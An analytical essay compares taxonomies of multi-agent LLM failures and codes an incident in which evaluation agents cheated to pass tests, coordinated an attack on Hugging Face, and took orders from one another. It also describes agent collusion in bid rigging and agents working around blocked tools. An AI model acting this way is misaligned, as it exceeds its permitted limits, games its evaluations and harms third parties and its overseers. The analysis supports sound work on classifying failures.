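The GitHub episodes had been a harder test. For example, 65 of them are input formatting failures, a type that appears in none of the original literature records, so a codebook based on the papers alone would have had no evidence for it. Another kind of source, such as a company's private logs, could expose similar gaps.

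The scheme's general codes, which record who was responsible for a failure but not how it happened, make high coverage easier to reach. The general non-agentic code is the third most common type on GitHub, with 77 episodes (6.4%). All 77 count as covered, although a developer learns little more from the label than that the agent wasn't mainly to blame.

A taxonomy with the single category "something went wrong" would cover every failure and be useless. General codes are still better than guesses when a bug report contains too little evidence. The sensible solution is to report coverage both with and without them. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the 68 matching records received a general code, so it is unclear how informative the 98.6% coverage figure is.

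### Describing failures before seeing the categories

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* presents a taxonomy of failures in debates among LLM agents. In most of these debates, several agents first answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own for up to four more rounds. The researchers built the taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, using language models and some manual editing. Its six broad categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

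To test the taxonomy, the researchers had three people who hadn't seen it describe what went wrong in each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates. The researchers then matched these descriptions to their labels. A fine-grained label fit 93.4% of the errors and a broad category fit 98.1%, so nearly 5% fit only a broad category.

Annotators working from a fixed list may see only the failures they have been told to look for, and free description avoids this problem. However, the researchers themselves decided whether each description fitted a label, and they don't report testing debates from outside the collection they used to build the taxonomy. The percentages therefore show only that the categories capture what people notice in these debates. The researchers acknowledge that the collection includes no long tasks in which agents work mainly through files or memory. None of the six categories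 would fit the calendar agent's disclosure of the firm's price limit.

The paper also reports an automated coverage score of 1.000, but this score only measures whether the cases in a parent category also belong to at least one of its subcategories. A failure outside all the parent categories can't lower it.

#### How many traces it takes to find a rare failure

The researchers also checked how many of their labels would turn up in smaller samples. Fifty failed debates were enough to find all the broad categories but only 81% of the finest labels. That share rose to 95% with 500 debates and 99% with 2,000. It had to reach 100% with the full collection, because the labels came from that collection.

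One label, for agents that misread a tool's output or other evidence, applied to only 14 of the 3,211 debates. A random sample of 150 debates would have a 52% chance of containing no such case. MAST's founding collection also had 150 traces, and although they came from different systems, a failure that rare could easily have been missing from them. A failure's rarity doesn't indicate how much damage it does.

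#### Errors in correct debates

A taxonomy built from failed runs might also lack categories for errors in runs that succeed. The researchers had GPT-5.4-nano list the errors in 500 debates that reached the correct answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them and an average of 2.4 per debate. Only 0.6% of these errors matched no label. That is encouraging because the taxonomy wasn't built from correct debates, but a language model did the work that people had done in the other test.

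The more interesting result is which errors were common in both groups:

| Error | Correct debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that failed debates differ from successful ones less in the mistakes agents make than in whether the agents recover from them. This is plausible but partly true by definition. One of the recovery labels, *failed recovery after disagreement*, is only for debates where the agents don't turn a disagreement into a correct final answer, so it can hardly apply to a debate that ended correctly.

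The model also received different instructions for the two groups. The instructions for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the instructions for correct debates asked for any errors. This may explain why communication errors appeared in 35% of correct debates and only 18% of failed ones. The researchers sensibly interpret only the large differences between the groups.

### Agents that work for different people

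Different gaps appear in other kinds of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* draws on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent works for its own *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions it keeps private. Each agent has its own documents and login details, and the agents can exchange information only through messages. Some share a goal, such as preparing a legal document, while others represent buyers and sellers.

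The researchers derived 20 failure modes and looked for the nearest MAST mode to each. They found none for seven:

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only when the task names what the other holds |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent concludes that it can't do something because one of its tools was refused |
| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable without asking the listed agent that has it |
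| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two agents file records that disagree when they have to match |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace an action back to the authority behind it |
| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents coordinate to defeat rules that their principals rely on |
| Temporal-validity failure | An agent gets the timing of an authority wrong, for example by using a lapsed approval |

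Collusion depends on separate interests. In a simulated car market, one buyer's agent agreed to hold back its offers so that another could close a deal. A different agent refused the same proposal and called it bid rigging. The researchers saw collusion only when the instructions encouraged it, so these runs don't show that agents would collude unprompted.

Agents can fail to discover a capability they have even when they don't serve separate principals. In one run, two requests through an agent's web tool were rejected, and the agent told its colleague that it had no web access, although it could have reached the web from the command line. An agent working alone could make the same mistake, so this is a gap in MAST's coverage of single agents too.

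*Confident false missing* might also fit MAST. In a legal task, an agent listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent had it. This resembles MAST's failure to ask for clarification, the mode the researchers match to an agent that never contacts the others. They describe their mapping as approximate, and other annotators could reasonably count six or eight missing modes instead of seven.

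One candidate for the eighth is disclosing private information to another principal's agent, which would cover the calendar agent's price note. The researchers match this mode with MAST's information withholding and call it "reframed". But revealing too much is the opposite of withholding, so an annotator could hardly use the MAST label for it.

In the other direction, the paper drops three MAST modes: step repetition, loss of conversation history, and conversation reset. However, an agent that keeps its own history can still lose part of it. Task derailment and unawareness of termination conditions don't appear in the comparison either. Yet the paper describes groups of agents that keep questioning each other and never submit their work. It classifies these loops as *delegation without integration*, which it matches with MAST's ignored input.

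### Coding the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test because it happened after Cemri and colleagues published MAST and Microsoft released version 2 of its taxonomy. Li and colleagues had frozen their codebook only for papers, and nobody had applied it to this case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

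The author assigned the codes below based on the public reports. The Microsoft codes are the closest matches among the categories described earlier. The codes for Li and colleagues are again based partly on the names of the types.

| Part of the incident | MAST | Microsoft, version 2 | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke the rules to pass their assigned test | Disobey task specification | Excessive agency | Agentic or mixed; probably constraint modelling failure |
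| Agents with separate tasks organised a joint attack | Task derailment, for those that dropped their own task | Insufficient isolation, for the shared service | Agent interaction; type unclear |
| An agent took orders from another agent | No clear match | Goal hijacking, if the other agent counts as an attacker | Agent interaction or self-regulation; type unclear |
| Hugging Face lost private data and control of some systems | No clear match | A consequence of excessive agency | The codes for the actions that caused the harm |

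#### Unauthorised pursuit of an assigned goal

The label *Disobey task specification* is correct but conveys very little, because it covers both an agent that overlooks a formatting rule and one that notices a limit and breaks it. During the attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Most of MAST describes agents that are bad at their task, but these agents pursued theirs too persistently. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

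The taxonomy for agents with different principals has a closer match, *environment probing*, in which an agent that can't reach a goal legitimately looks for a workaround. The taxonomy's researchers saw a much smaller case when an agent without internet access found that it could search the web through its model provider's service. The agent's team got full marks for the answer.

Responsibility is also hard to classify. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which fits Li and colleagues' mixed label. The earliest responsible stage is uncertain because OpenAI says only that the probing it had rewarded in training may have contributed. If that is enough evidence, the stage is training; otherwise, it is execution.

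#### Coordination among hundreds of agents

MAST's inter-agent modes cover agents that withhold information, ignore each other or misunderstand what is needed. At Hugging Face, the agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes waited for each other's permission, and this cooperation made the attack worse. An annotator looking for failures of cooperation could find none in some of these exchanges. *Collusion against the mechanism* is a closer match, but its taxonomy assumes agents with different principals, and all of these agents were working on OpenAI's evaluations.

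Labelling each agent's run separately causes another problem. METR reports that the roughly 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Labelling each agent's transcript with MAST could produce hundreds of runs marked *disobey task specification*, as if the same failure had happened independently hundreds of times. Li and colleagues' method would split the runs into even smaller episodes. Neither scheme has a code that links one agent's request for help to another agent's answer, so the labels would not show how the attack was organised.

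Some agents also stopped pursuing their own task. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and another hesitated to attack Hugging Face until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. "Goal hijacking" describes the effect well, but Microsoft defines it by adversarial instructions. That definition doesn't clearly cover orders from an agent that is breaking the operator's rules but isn't an outside attacker.

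#### Harm to a third party

None of the three schemes has a code for who was harmed. The agents attacked both OpenAI's internal systems and Hugging Face's. An annotator could give both attacks the same codes, even though Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation. Incident databases name the victim but usually leave out the mechanism. Recording both would require a separate field for the affected party, alongside the categories for what the agents did.

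#### The control-incident definition

The US agencies' term *control incident* fits the attack as a whole much better than any category above, because it covers breaches of a task's limits that nobody instructed, by any number of agents. But it doesn't distinguish an incident involving two agents from one involving 700, or an attack on another company from a breach that harms nobody.

The term "control incident" has the same weakness as a general code. An agent that deleted a database against its user's instructions could also have caused a control incident, even if it had misunderstood the request and never contacted another agent. An organisation can use the term to decide which events to investigate, but a developer deciding what to repair would learn more from OpenAI's four patterns.

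### Could the list ever be complete?

Microsoft added seven categories to its original 27 in 14 months. Over a similar period, Li and colleagues placed 68 of 69 new records without adding any categories. These results partly measure different things, although they seem to conflict.

Some of Microsoft's additions only subdivide older categories. For example, Microsoft acknowledges that version 1 covered *function compromise* before MCP and similar protocols became standard, and it has now added *MCP or plugin abuse* for attacks specific to those protocols. An annotator using Li and colleagues' test might well have put those attacks in the older category and reported that nothing was missing. The seven additions therefore can't be counted as seven gaps in version 1.

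Attackers also have a reason to look for failures that defenders haven't listed, and new products give them more places to look. Microsoft expects more categories to emerge as agents gain larger memories, create other agents and operate in the physical world. Researchers who report how an agent failed a benchmark aren't under the same pressure to describe new kinds of failure.

A stable set of broad categories is plausible. Almost any failure has to enter a workflow at some stage, which is probably one reason Li and colleagues needed no new stages. The debate researchers also found all their broad categories in just 50 traces. The detailed list is harder to complete. Li and colleagues recommend leaving it open, and Hugging Face suggests that even a familiar stage such as execution can hide a new form of organisation.

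An open list of categories needs a way to record failures that don't fit. The language models behind the debate taxonomy could describe an error without assigning it an existing label. The researchers grouped these unlabeled descriptions and used the coherent groups to propose new labels. When annotators have to choose one of 14 modes, a failure that fits none of them gets the wrong label.
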